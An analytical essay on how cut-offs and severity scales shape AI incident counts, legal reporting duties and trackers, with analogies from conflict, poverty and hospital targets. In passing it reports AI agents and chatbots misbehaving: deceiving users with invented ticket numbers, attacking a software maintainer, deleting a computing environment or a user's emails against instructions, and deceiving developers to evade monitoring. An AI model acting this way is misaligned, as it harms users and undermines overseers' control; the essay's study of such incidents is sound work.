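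When many posts score near the cut-off, small changes in the evidence can also change the count a lot. The number of incidents is 3.8 times as high at a cut-off of 5 as at a cut-off of 6. If the step from 5 to 4 is equally steep, better screenshots that raised every post's score by one point would make the count 3.8 times as high, even if AI systems behaved the same way. The number of screened posts also rose by a factor of 1.7. Together, the two changes would multiply the count by about 6.5, which is more than the rise that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found. They acknowledge that people may have started to share better evidence. The trend at cut-offs of 6 and 7 wouldn't rule this out, because better evidence would raise those counts too. Comparing the evidence in early and late posts that describe the same kind of behaviour would be a more direct check.

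More people were also using AI agents by the end of the study. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes how often people report harm, how much they use AI and how often each use causes harm. If the use of agents grew fivefold, the count could have risen without any change in the risk per use. The rise would still matter to someone worried about the total damage, but it wouldn't show that models had become more inclined to scheme.

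The think tank has continued to count incidents through its Loss of Control Observatory, which the AI Security Institute funds. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), reports 158 incidents in June, 306 in July and a running total of 1,664. July's figure was nearly double June's, and the OECD monitor's entry for it is titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). But the original study had already counted 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March, or 10.0 a day, compared with 9.9 a day in July. Unless the observatory has since changed what it counts, incidents in July only returned to the level of early March.

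The three trackers produce very different totals for the same summer. The observatory counted 306 incidents in July alone. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 across May, June and July. The OECD monitor recorded the observatory's entire July total as one incident.

### Where conflict researchers draw the line

Researchers who count wars have faced this problem for longer. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counts a dispute involving a government as an armed conflict once fighting between the two sides causes at least 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year. It calls the conflict a war if there are at least 1,000 such deaths in the year. The Correlates of War project, which began in the United States in the 1960s, also built its lists of wars around a threshold of 1,000 deaths.

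Changing the threshold for counting an event changes both the total and the trend. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 conflicts involving a government in 2024, the most in any year since its data begin in 1946. Only 11 of them met the higher threshold for a war, which was the most since 2016 but not a record.

The Troubles in Northern Ireland count as an armed conflict under a threshold of 25 deaths a year, but never as a war under a threshold of 1,000, because fewer than 500 people died even in 1972, the worst year. A study that used only the higher threshold would leave out a conflict that lasted about three decades and killed around 3,500 people.

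The choice can also change what researchers conclude about causes. Hegre and Sambanis (2006), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Empirical Results on Civil War Onset*, tested 88 variables that other researchers had used to explain civil wars. Low income and a large population were among the robust predictors, but measures of ethnic difference were robust only for lower-level armed conflict. A researcher might therefore have reached opposite conclusions about whether ethnic difference mattered, depending on how severe a conflict had to be to count. Similarly, an AI researcher trying to explain which systems scheme could get different answers from the 698 incidents than from the 30.

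A death count has an advantage over the 0 to 9 rubric because it measures one thing. The Uppsala program also publishes data on individual clashes, with low, best and high estimates of the deaths in each. This keeps uncertainty about the evidence separate from the size of the event and lets other researchers set their own thresholds. But the data still omit smaller conflicts, because they cover only groups whose fighting has caused at least 25 deaths in at least one year.

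### What companies must report by law

The law needs a line too, because a company has to know when its duty to report begins. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare the main legal tests. None of these laws defines "incident" on its own. They define a narrower group of events that companies must report:

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act (applies from 2027) |
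|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
| Who reports | Companies that provide or deploy high-risk AI systems, and providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models |
| Deadline | For high-risk systems, 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |

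Under the EU AI Act, an incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

California's law covers four kinds of event, three of which require actual harm. The first is a death or injury after someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work). The second is a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

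The fourth kind of incident doesn't require harm. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Deception doesn't count if it happens during a test designed to produce it. New York originally planned a definition based on at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, but its amended law adopts California's.

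Most of the incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe would fall below these thresholds. The agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer injured nobody and didn't deceive its developer, so the incident wouldn't meet California's test, despite having the highest score in the study. The chatbot Grok told a user for months about review queues and ticket numbers that didn't exist. California's fourth category wouldn't cover that either, because Grok deceived a user rather than its developer.

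The EU AI Act's test also has gaps. A coding agent at Amazon caused a 13-hour outage by deleting and rebuilding a computing environment. Even if that environment counted as critical infrastructure, the outage would be unlikely to qualify, because the Act requires the disruption to be irreversible and the service was restored. The case most likely to qualify is a murder-suicide in which, according to a lawsuit, a chatbot encouraged the paranoid beliefs behind the act, since the law includes deaths that a system indirectly leads to. Even then, the company would have to report it only if the law's duties covered its system.

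Most near misses also don't count as incidents. If an agent tries to shut down a hospital's systems and a technician stops it in time, the event doesn't meet the European test, because nothing in the hospital was harmed. It would meet California's test only if the attempt involved deceiving the developer in the way the law describes. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but no widely used system does this for AI.

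Events that do qualify may also stay hidden from the public. Mengesha and colleagues note that the European reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them, and that the American laws don't require public disclosure.

### A firm rule or a grade for every report

A legal duty to report incidents needs a firm rule, because a company that can be punished for failing to report must be able to tell in advance what it has to report. "Anything with a confidence of 5 or more" would be a poor basis for a fine. A high threshold also keeps regulators from getting too many trivial reports, but they then learn little about the failures that come before a disaster, and companies have a reason to judge that an event fell just short. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) considers voluntary reporting alongside mandatory thresholds.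 Voluntary reporting seems a good way to collect near misses without making each one a legal matter.

A public tracker has more freedom, because being listed doesn't automatically lead to a penalty. Recording every report and grading its evidence would preserve weak early signs of a new kind of failure and let researchers change the threshold later, but it isn't really feasible. Shaffer Shane and colleagues had to discard 95% of their posts after a quick screening with a cheap model, and their search terms had already limited which posts they collected. A large set of weak reports is also easy to misuse, because someone would probably describe 183,420 graded posts as 183,420 incidents.

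Graded scoring also requires judgement. Mengesha and colleagues grade the evidence behind their estimates in four tiers, from direct measurement down to a refusal to estimate. They decline to give a figure if experts can't agree on one or if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. This rule is another cut-off, but it is useful because it stops a tracker from presenting missing data as an absence of harm.

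A public tracker would probably work best with a low, fixed threshold for entry and separate grades for the events it includes. Entry should depend on facts that most people could check, such as whether a particular event occurred, whether an AI system was involved and whether a source describes what happened. The tracker could then grade the strength of the evidence and the harm on separate scales, and label near misses. This would keep a doubtful report of a disaster from getting the same score as a certain report of a nuisance.

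This would take more work than a single score, and editors would still disagree about some entries. But the observatory could get much of the benefit with almost no extra work, because it already has a score for every post it screened. It could publish monthly counts at each score from 4 to 9, and readers could then see whether a rise in the count at 5 also appeared at 7.

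## Rating how severe an incident was

A tracker can also grade the harm in each incident it includes. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the MIT AI Incident Tracker does this for 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database. An LLM reads the reports about each incident and rates 13 kinds of harm on five levels, from Negligible to Catastrophic.

MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the tracker, wrote definitions of these levels for a survey in which experts estimated future harm from AI. Here are three of the ten kinds of harm in that version:

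| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | None to $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
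| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Data on more than 1 million people, or worse |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Total surveillance or a global loss of privacy |

The levels are so wide that a crash killing one person gets the same rating as one killing 99. A loss of $50 billion doesn't fit any level. The top level for physical harm covers disasters far larger than anything in an incident database, so in practice the tracker has at most four levels of physical harm.

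The lowest level causes a different problem because it combines small harms with no harm. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, this level, Negligible, includes incidents with no reported harm of the type being rated. If the number of people losing $5,000 to AI scams rose tenfold, each of those incidents would still score 1 for financial loss, the same as an incident in which nobody lost money.

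Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed the tracker's ratings of 1,498 incidents. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents (78%) had a rating of 1, and nobody can tell from the rating how many of those involved a loss. The data also contain some zeros, but the LLM doesn't reserve 1 for small harms. It gave one incident involving airplane passengers a 4 for physical harm and a 1 for malicious content, where the 1 presumably means there was no malicious content.

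### Where the scale came from

The tracker's categories come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's annotators first classified 100 incidents in the AI Incident Database, giving each a single overall severity rating. As the database's *CSETv0* shows, each level above the lowest covered both harm and near misses, so "severe" applied whether a few people had died or almost died.

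The annotators also recorded whether anyone had died, as true or false, and marked eight incidents as fatal. But they rated only six incidents as severe and at most one as critical, the level above. At least one fatal incident must therefore have had a lower rating, or none, although under the definitions any death should be rated severe or above. Someone searching for fatal incidents by severity would have missed at least one that was marked as fatal in the true-or-false field.

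*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) describes CSET's later framework, which dropped the severity rating and left it to future work. The framework separates harm that happened from harm that nearly happened or plausibly could. It also suggests ten kinds of harm. The five tangible kinds are physical harm, financial loss, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. The five intangible kinds are harmful content, unequal treatment, and harm to rights, democratic norms or privacy.

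The MIT tracker took these ten kinds of harm and added the five levels, which measure the size of a harm, but it dropped CSET's distinction between harm that happened and harm that didn't. It has since added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know or can trust) and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

### How well raters agree

MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a small pilot study of the tracker's reliability. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately rated ten incidents, then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a consensus. Before that discussion, their weighted kappa was 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the incident's risk level under the EU AI Act (from minimal to unacceptable).

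An agreement of 0.31 is low for a scale with written definitions. This may be partly because most harms are rare. Each reviewer gave ten severity ratings per incident, and most of the resulting 100 ratings may have been 1s.

The researchers then compared eight LLMs' ratings with the consensus. On severity, several models agreed with the consensus at least as well as the two reviewers had agreed with each other, and Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5 agreed most closely. The models did much worse on the EU risk levels, where four of the eight had a negative kappa, meaning their agreement was worse than chance.

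To fix this, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' explanations for their EU ratings and propose five clarifications to the prompt. They tested each clarification separately and then all of them together. With the combined clarifications, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the agreement between the reviewers on each of the tracker's five classifications, which also cover the cause of the incident and the type of risk.

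This result is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because the researchers revised the prompt and judged the revision on the same ten incidents. They plan to hold back some reviewed incidents in a larger study, which would show whether the clarifications help with new cases. Ten incidents are also too few to measure accuracy precisely. If a model gave seven of them exactly the right EU level, the 95% interval for its true accuracy would run from 40% to 89%.

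Comparing the models with a consensus also makes them look better than they are, and the agreement they had to match on severity was only 0.31. The tracker's website describes the LLM's agreement with experts as comparable to that between two experts. This is true in the pilot, but it is little evidence that the severity ratings are reliable.

The researchers also ran each model three times on the same incidents. Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94% of the time on average, and Haiku 4.5 only 69%. Haiku was one of the best models at rating severity, but because its answers varied so much, it might not score as well in another run.

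Mylius (2025) reported in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that earlier spot-checks by the tracker's developer suggested the LLM's severity rating was one or two points away from a human's for about 20% of incidents, with more errors for harms that depend on wording than for harms with numbers attached. These errors matter most at the upper levels, where incidents are rare. Giudici and colleagues found ten incidents rated 5 for direct financial harm, which under the survey definitions means a loss of at least $100 billion each. Ten such losses seems too many, and there are few enough to check by hand. If the LLM had wrongly given a 5 to just 1% of the other incidents, it would have added about 15 to that level.

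### A yes-or-no flag that raters found difficult

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, a study of harm to children, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents, mostly from the OECD monitor. They recorded the kind of harm to the child, any wider harm to society, and the failure that most directly led to the harm, but they didn't rate severity. When they couldn't confirm from reports whether the harm had fully happened, they used a yes-or-no flag to mark a plausible worst case.

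Two researchers independently coded a random 150 incidents before discussing them:

| What they coded | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Category of harm | Krippendorff's alpha 0.73 |
| Type of failure | Krippendorff's alpha 0.67 |
| Worst-case flag (yes or no) | Kappa 0.58 |

Coders agreed least on the yes-or-no flag, even though they had eleven categories to choose from for harm to the child alone. The two agreement statistics aren't identical, and the flag's kappa could be low partly because one answer was rare. But coders probably agreed less on the flag because it was harder to judge. They can often find the kind of harm in a news report, but must guess how bad an unconfirmed event could have been. Jiao and colleagues treat the flag as indicative only.

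Hoffmann and Frase found a similar pattern when CSET's annotators decided whether harm had occurred. The annotators agreed most about deaths and less about intangible harms. In one incident, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball, so viewers missed much of the match. Some people would call that a disappointment, while others would say the referee or the fans suffered emotional distress. Replacing a five-level scale with a yes-or-no question wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it is about whether there was any harm.

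### What goes wrong when levels are averaged

Someone comparing two kinds of AI system might average the severity levels of the incidents involving each kind, which assumes that each step up the scale is equally large.

Suppose systems A and B each cause ten incidents with financial losses. All ten of A's are at level 3. Six of B's are at level 2 and four are at level 4.

| Numbers given to levels 1 to 5 | A's average | B's average | Which looks worse |
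|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.0 | 2.8 | A |
| 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 3.0 | 3.2 | B |

Both sets of numbers keep the levels in the same order, but they rank the two systems in opposite orders. Suppose losses at levels 2, 3 and 4 are $100,000, $10 million and $1 billion. System A would have cost its victims $100 million and system B just over $4 billion, about 40 times as much. The usual numbering still makes A look worse.

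The average level has some meaning in this example because each loss is 100 times the one a level below. It tracks the geometric mean of the losses, which is $10 million for A and about $4 million for B. The geometric mean describes the size of a typical incident, but it is a poor measure of total damage, which a few huge losses can dominate. This interpretation doesn't work for physical harm, because death can't be expressed as a multiple of severe injury.

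Averaging across different kinds of harm also assumes that level 3 for privacy is as bad as level 3 for physical harm. Mylius does not claim this and offers the levels only as a guide within each category. Counting incidents can rely on the same assumption. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *High Severity Multiple Categories* reports that incidents with moderate or high scores in several categories almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. That count applies a cut-off in each category and then treats reaching it in one category as equivalent to reaching it in another.

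### Methods meant to use only the order

In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) propose a score, AIH, that is supposed to avoid assuming any distance between severity levels. They sort the cases from least to most severe and plot a curve with the share of cases at or below each level on the horizontal axis and the level's rank divided by the number of levels, $M$, on the vertical axis. AIH is the area under the curve.

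The area is easy to work out. The cases at rank $k$, which make up a share $f_k$ of the total, form a strip with width $f_k$ and average height $(k - \tfrac12)/M$. Adding up the strips gives

$$\text{AIH} = \sum_{k=1}^{M} f_k\,\frac{k-\tfrac12}{M} = \frac{\bar r - \tfrac12}{M}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average rank. So AIH is the average level on a different scale, with the levels numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Changing the numbers attached to the levels has no effect on it, but only because AIH replaces them with equally spaced ranks.

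In the example above, AIH is 0.50 for A and 0.46 for B. If the scale's designers add a level between 3 and 4 that no incident falls in, B's four worst incidents move from rank 4 to rank 5. The scores become 0.42 for A and 0.45 for B, so the ranking reverses even though the incidents are the same.

Vei and colleagues also apply AIH in a questionable way. They used 816 annotations from AIAAIC, another public repository of AI incidents, which recorded who was harmed but not how badly. They therefore ranked the victims, from artists and content creators at the bottom to the general public at the top, which means an artist's death would count for less than a minor nuisance to the public. Political and economic harm scored highest, at 0.85, and physical harm scored 0.73.

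They describe the ranking as an illustration that users can replace. In their tests, swapping up to five pairs of neighbouring groups barely changed the order of the harms, but the score for physical harm ranged from 0.13 to 0.86 across all possible rankings of the groups. Neither test varied the spacing between ranks.

Giudici and colleagues applied AIH to the MIT tracker and then tried a different method. The tracker rates each kind of harm three times, for direct harm, indirect harm and harm that the LLM infers from the report. Giudici and colleagues counted the incidents at each level under each heading, then measured how unevenly the incidents were spread across the levels. Their measure, based on a shape called a Lorenz zonoid, extends the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality.

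Environmental damage scored highest, at 0.461. But this measure ignores the order of the levels, so it is high whenever nearly all incidents share one level, whether Negligible or Catastrophic. If every incident had the same level under all three headings, the score would be 0.462. Environmental damage comes close because hardly any incidents caused it. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* reports that only one incident has scored above 1 for direct environmental damage.

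Malicious content had the highest AIH for direct harm but came last on the new measure. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value doesn't imply greater severity, but they also suggest that the top categories may deserve closer examination when governments or companies set priorities. That seems a poor use of the measure, since it would direct attention to the harm with the fewest reported cases.

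A comparison that really uses only the order is simpler. For each level, calculate the share of incidents at that level or above:

| | Level 2 or above | Level 3 or above | Level 4 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| System B | 100% | 40% | 40% |

If one system had the higher share in at least one column and the lower share in none, its average would be higher under every numbering that kept the levels in order. Here A has the higher share in one column and B in another, so the levels alone can't determine which is worse. An analyst would need the actual losses, or a judgment about how many level 3 incidents are as bad as one level 4 incident.

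### Scales that are meant to guide action

Nuclear regulators have long used the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which has seven levels. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, says that each level is about ten times as severe as the one below. One event at level 5 is therefore roughly as severe as 100 at level 3, a comparison that the MIT levels don't support. INES also has a binary division. According to the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, events at levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" and those at levels 4 to 7 are "accidents".

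The IAEA advises against using INES to trigger an emergency response or to compare safety between countries. The scale is meant for communicating the significance of an event to the public and governments. An emergency team has to act before anyone knows the full extent of the damage, so it needs its own triggers. Countries also differ in which minor events they report, so a country with many low-level events may just be more open about them.

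The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has proposed warning levels for the risk that people lose control of AI systems. In Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the levels depend on where evidence of worrying behaviour, such as deception or avoiding shutdown, has appeared:

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Only in research or controlled tests |
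| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that agree |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more kinds of behaviour in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections don't work and harm is on a large scale |

These levels describe the overall situation, so they can rise without any single severe incident. That suits a risk that may build up gradually. But level 4 lists several conditions, and the institute doesn't specify whether meeting one is enough. If it is, an agent that deletes a user's emails against her instructions could put the world at level 4, because it caused measurable harm. If all the conditions are necessary, the same evidence might support only level 2. The institute has also left specific responses to later papers, so the scale doesn't yet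 include guidance on what a government should do when the level rises.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) links severity to the decision about how to respond to an incident. Its framework has eight criteria and three outcomes: escalate the incident for international coordination, send an alert to share information, or discard it. One route to escalation requires a severity of at least 4 on the MIT scale in at least one category, and effects that spread across borders.

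In a test of the framework on ten incidents, the cut-off at level 4 caused trouble in two. In one, people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. The other involved psychological harm from chatbots. OpenAI had estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, though this doesn't mean ChatGPT caused them.

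Under the written definitions, both cases scored 3 in several categories and 4 in none. Gomez and colleagues still escalated both after grouping the individual events and assessing them together. That decision seems right, but it relied on the assessors' judgement of the combined severity, because the scale had no rule for combining categories. Someone applying the definitions literally would have rated both cases 3.

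A separate category for psychological harm, which the MIT tracker now has, would help with the second case. Combining categories is harder. A rule that three ratings of 3 make a 4 would raise the rating of the Grok images, but it would also count one harm three times, since a single image can count as harmful content, a violation of rights and a breach of privacy.

Under the framework, an incident is escalated at once, without a severity rating, if a model helps someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if someone steals a model's weights, or if a developer loses control of a model. Gomez and colleagues take this approach from the World Health Organization, which requires countries to report any case of smallpox. A yes-or-no trigger makes sense for these events because waiting to see how much harm follows could leave too little time to prevent it.

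### When a flag is better than five levels

For environmental damage, the tracker would lose almost nothing by replacing the five levels with a yes or no. Nearly every incident is at level 1, and a yes/no flag would separate "none reported" from "some", which the current ratings don't do. Adding the flag would also take little work. In Mylius's account of the system, the LLM identifies the harms that the reports describe before rating them in a separate step, so it already judges whether a harm is present.

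A flag is also better than graded levels for harms that people can verify but can't easily measure, such as a wrongful arrest caused by a facial recognition error. Two raters may agree that the arrest happened but disagree about whether the restriction of rights was "limited" or "significant". For vaguer harms, such as damage to democratic norms, a flag would probably be as unreliable as the levels unless it were tied to a specific question, like whether a fake recording of a candidate circulated before an election.

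Levels are more useful where harm varies greatly in size. A flag for financial loss would treat thefts of $50 and $50 million as equal, and as AI systems spread, small losses could become so numerous that they hide the large ones. Where reports give a figure, recording it is better than recording a level, because an analyst can convert figures into any set of levels later but can't recover them from the levels. Mengesha and colleagues have an LLM extract the quantity of harm from each incident, such as the number of people affected, and add up the quantities over a period. They checked this method against human raters, but call the comparison a sanity check because it involved one model, one run and only a few raters for each topic.

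No one seems to have tested whether present/absent flags would improve agreement on the tracker's incidents. The June pilot's scores don't show this directly, because a 1 could mean either no harm or slight harm. The researchers could calculate how often the two reviewers agreed that a harm reached level 2, and compare that with the 0.31 for the full scale.

A flag for any kind of harm needs a third value for "unclear". When CSET's annotators classified their first 100 incidents, they recorded 41 as having caused harm and 15 as near misses, and couldn't tell whether the other 44 had caused harm. If they had been forced to choose yes or no for those 44, the share of incidents with actual harm could have been anywhere from 41% to 85%, depending on their guesses.

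## How people respond to a cut-off

An incident already in a tracker stays the same when an editor moves a cut-off. But schools, hospitals and companies can change what they do if they know beforehand that a cut-off will decide their income or their freedom to sell a product.

A hypothetical school loses money if too few of its pupils pass a test. Each pupil's score varies between sittings with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a term of extra teaching raises the expected score by 5 points.

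| Pupil's expected score | Chance of passing without the teaching | Chance with it | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points below the pass mark | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5 |
| 20 points below | 2.3% | 6.7% | 4.4 |
| 5 points below | 31% | 50% | 19 |
| 20 points above | 97.7% | 99.4% | 1.7 |

All four pupils learn the same amount, but teaching the one who is 5 points below the pass mark raises the school's pass rate about 39 times as much as teaching the one who is 30 points below. If the school got credit for every point scored, it would gain equally from teaching any of them.

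A company that wants its model to stay below a capability threshold has the same reason to concentrate on close cases. Lowering a measured score by 5 points helps the company most when the model would otherwise score just above the threshold.

### Counting the poor

Economists have worked out the mathematics of this problem for measures of poverty. The usual measure, the headcount, is the share of people whose income is below a poverty line, so it is a binary score averaged over a population. In *Poverty* (Sen, 1976), Amartya Sen objected that the headcount fails two modest requirements. A measure of poverty should rise when a poor person loses income and when a poor person's money goes to someone richer. Sen pointed out that the headcount can stay the same while the poor fall much further below the line.

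In 1984 James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke proposed a family of indices that includes the headcount. They developed it partly to measure food poverty in Kenya, and the World Bank and many governments now use it. Foster, Greer and Thorbecke (2010), in *The Foster-Greer-Thorbecke Poverty Measures*, look back on the formula:

$$P_\alpha = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\left(\frac{z-y_i}{z}\right)^{\alpha}$$

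$z$ is the poverty line, $y_i$ is the income of poor person $i$, $q$ is the number of poor people and $n$ is the number of people in the whole population. The fraction in brackets is a person's shortfall as a share of the line. When $\alpha$ is 0, every poor person counts as 1 and the index is the headcount. When $\alpha$ is 1, it is the gap index, which adds up the shortfalls. When $\alpha$ is 2, it is the squared gap, so someone with twice the shortfall counts four times as much.

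Suppose the poverty line is 10 and three people out of ten are poor, with incomes of 9, 9 and 2. An official has 2 units to give away.

| What the official does | Incomes of the three | Headcount | Gap index | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9, 9, 2 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.066 |
| Gives 1 unit to each of the two nearest the line | 10, 10, 2 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.064 |
| Gives both units to the poorest | 9, 9, 4 | 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.038 |
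| Keeps the money, and moves 2 units from the poorest to the other two | 10, 10, 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.100 |

An official judged on the headcount should help the two people nearest the line. One judged on the squared gap should help the poorest, and one judged on the gap index has no reason to prefer either. Bourguignon and Fields (1990), in *Poverty Measures and Anti-Poverty Policy*, proved the general result that a government should start with the least poor to minimise the headcount or any other index with $\alpha$ below 1, and with the poorest when $\alpha$ is above 1.

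The last row is worse, because taking everything from the poorest person lowers the headcount as much as spending the whole budget on the other two. Bourguignon and Fields rule out such transfers in their model but note that allowing them would reduce the headcount even further.

A government that cares only about the number of people below the poverty line may also leave money unspent. In an example from the World Bank handbook *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a government has $1,000 for four poor people and spends $400 lifting two of them to the line. The remaining $600 isn't enough to lift either of the other two to the line, so spending it on them wouldn't reduce the headcount.

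The headcount also depends on whether someone exactly at the cut-off counts as poor. The table treats a person with an income of exactly 10 as not poor, as Foster and colleagues did in 2010. Sen and the original 1984 paper counted that person as poor, so under their rule the official would have to give each of the two people slightly more than 1 unit to change the headcount.

### A cut-off inside a graded index

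Sen's own solution was a graded index that gives the largest shortfall the most weight. Number the poor from 1 for the poorest to $q$ for the least poor, and the index is

$$S = \frac{2}{(q+1)\,n\,z}\sum_{i=1}^{q}(q+1-i)(z-y_i)$$

In the example, Sen's index starts at 0.135. Giving both units to the poorest person lowers it to 0.105, but lifting the two people nearest the line lowers it to 0.080. So an official who wanted the lowest score would neglect the poorest person here, just as under the headcount. Moving 2 units away from the poorest person also lowers the index, to 0.100.

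Under Sen's poverty index, people who reach the poverty line drop out of the calculation, which changes the weights on everyone who remains. Bourguignon and Fields show that the best policy under this index is sometimes to help the least poor, sometimes the poorest, and sometimes to divide the money between them. An index can therefore have many possible values and still reward people for moving cases across a line. Squaring each person's gap from the line avoids this, because someone just below the line then adds almost nothing to the index and moving them across barely changes it.

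### Pupils near the pass mark

Schools have responded to pass marks much as one would expect from the arithmetic. In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) compared pupils in Chicago's public schools who took tests after each of two reforms with earlier pupils who had started from similar scores. Both reforms judged schools by how many pupils reached a set standard. The city introduced one in 1996, and the other followed from No Child Left Behind, a federal law that took effect in 2002.

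Reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range but not among the weakest. The required standard differed between grades and years, and Neal and Schanzenbach conclude that teachers shifted attention towards pupils near whichever standard applied.

That isn't strictly threshold gaming if the pupils in the middle really learned more. But it harmed the weakest pupils, who missed out on improvements the reforms were supposed to bring them, and a rising pass rate would not have revealed this.

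### Patients near the four-hour limit

England's emergency departments provide evidence of both useful effort and gaming. From 2004 the government required hospitals to admit, transfer or discharge 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival, and it lowered this to 95% in 2010. By 2011/12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each patient over the limit, when the average patient brought in $140. Managers who kept missing the target were likely to lose their jobs.

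In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) studied how doctors responded to the four-hour target for emergency department waits; a 2019 draft by Gruber and colleagues gives more detail. They found a very large spike in the number of patients leaving the department right at four hours. They had no ordinary comparison group, because the target applied to every hospital and there was no systematic data from before it. They therefore used the waits of patients far from the limit to estimate the full distribution of waits without the target. This method assumes that the target didn't affect patients who left within three hours.

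Gruber and colleagues estimate that the target shortened affected patients' waits by 21 minutes on average, or 8%. Patients whom it moved from over the limit to under it waited an average of 59 minutes less. Doctors also ordered more tests and admitted more people to hospital wards. The extra admissions involved so little further treatment that Gruber and colleagues think many were made only to meet the target. Government payments for inpatient care rose by roughly 5% as a result.

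The placeholder admissions are threshold gaming, because they end the measured wait without giving the patient much more care. But deaths within 30 days fell by 14% among affected patients. Gruber and colleagues compared groups of patients to find out why. The reductions in deaths and in waiting both varied with how ill patients were. The reduction in deaths did not vary with how crowded the wards were, although crowding strongly affected the number of extra admissions. This suggests that the shorter waits saved lives, rather than the extra admissions.

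The estimate of deaths assumes that doctors did not choose healthier patients to hurry through. The hurried patients were similar to the others in age and other recorded characteristics, which supports this assumption, but doctors can see signs of illness that the records leave out. The effect also shrank to 3% after a year. Even so, the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* estimates the cost at about £20,000 to £30,000 per year of healthy life gained, which is within the range the health service normally accepts.

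A cut-off can do a lot of good even when people game it, especially if the easiest way to get under the line is mostly to do what the target is for, such as treating patients sooner. But like the headcount, the target doesn't measure how far over the line a case is. A hospital paid the same fine for a five-hour wait as for a twelve-hour one, so the fine gave it no reason to hurry once a patient was over the limit.

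### Graded indices get gamed too

The World Bank's *Doing Business* reports scored countries from 0 to 100 on how easy their rules made it to run a business, and ranked them by score. The Bank suspended the reports in 2020 after staff raised concerns about irregularities in the data, and ended them in 2021.

WilmerHale, a law firm the Bank hired to investigate, found that staff had changed China's data for the 2018 edition under pressure from senior managers. The changes raised China from 85th to 78th, the same rank as the year before. For the 2020 edition, staff changed Saudi Arabia's data so that the country replaced Jordan at the top of the list of most improved countries. Kristalina Georgieva, who was the Bank's chief executive when staff changed China's data, disputed the findings about her role.

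A defender of graded scores could argue, with some justification, that the ranking was the real problem, because it turned each country's score into a cut-off for the countries ranked next to it. The alterations kept China from falling in the rankings and put Saudi Arabia first on a list, and both are yes-or-no results. But a government that gains from every extra point has a reason to exaggerate whatever its score. Small changes to many inputs may also be harder to notice than a spike at four hours.

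### What has happened in AI, and what people fear

AI companies can respond to a capability threshold in several ways, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

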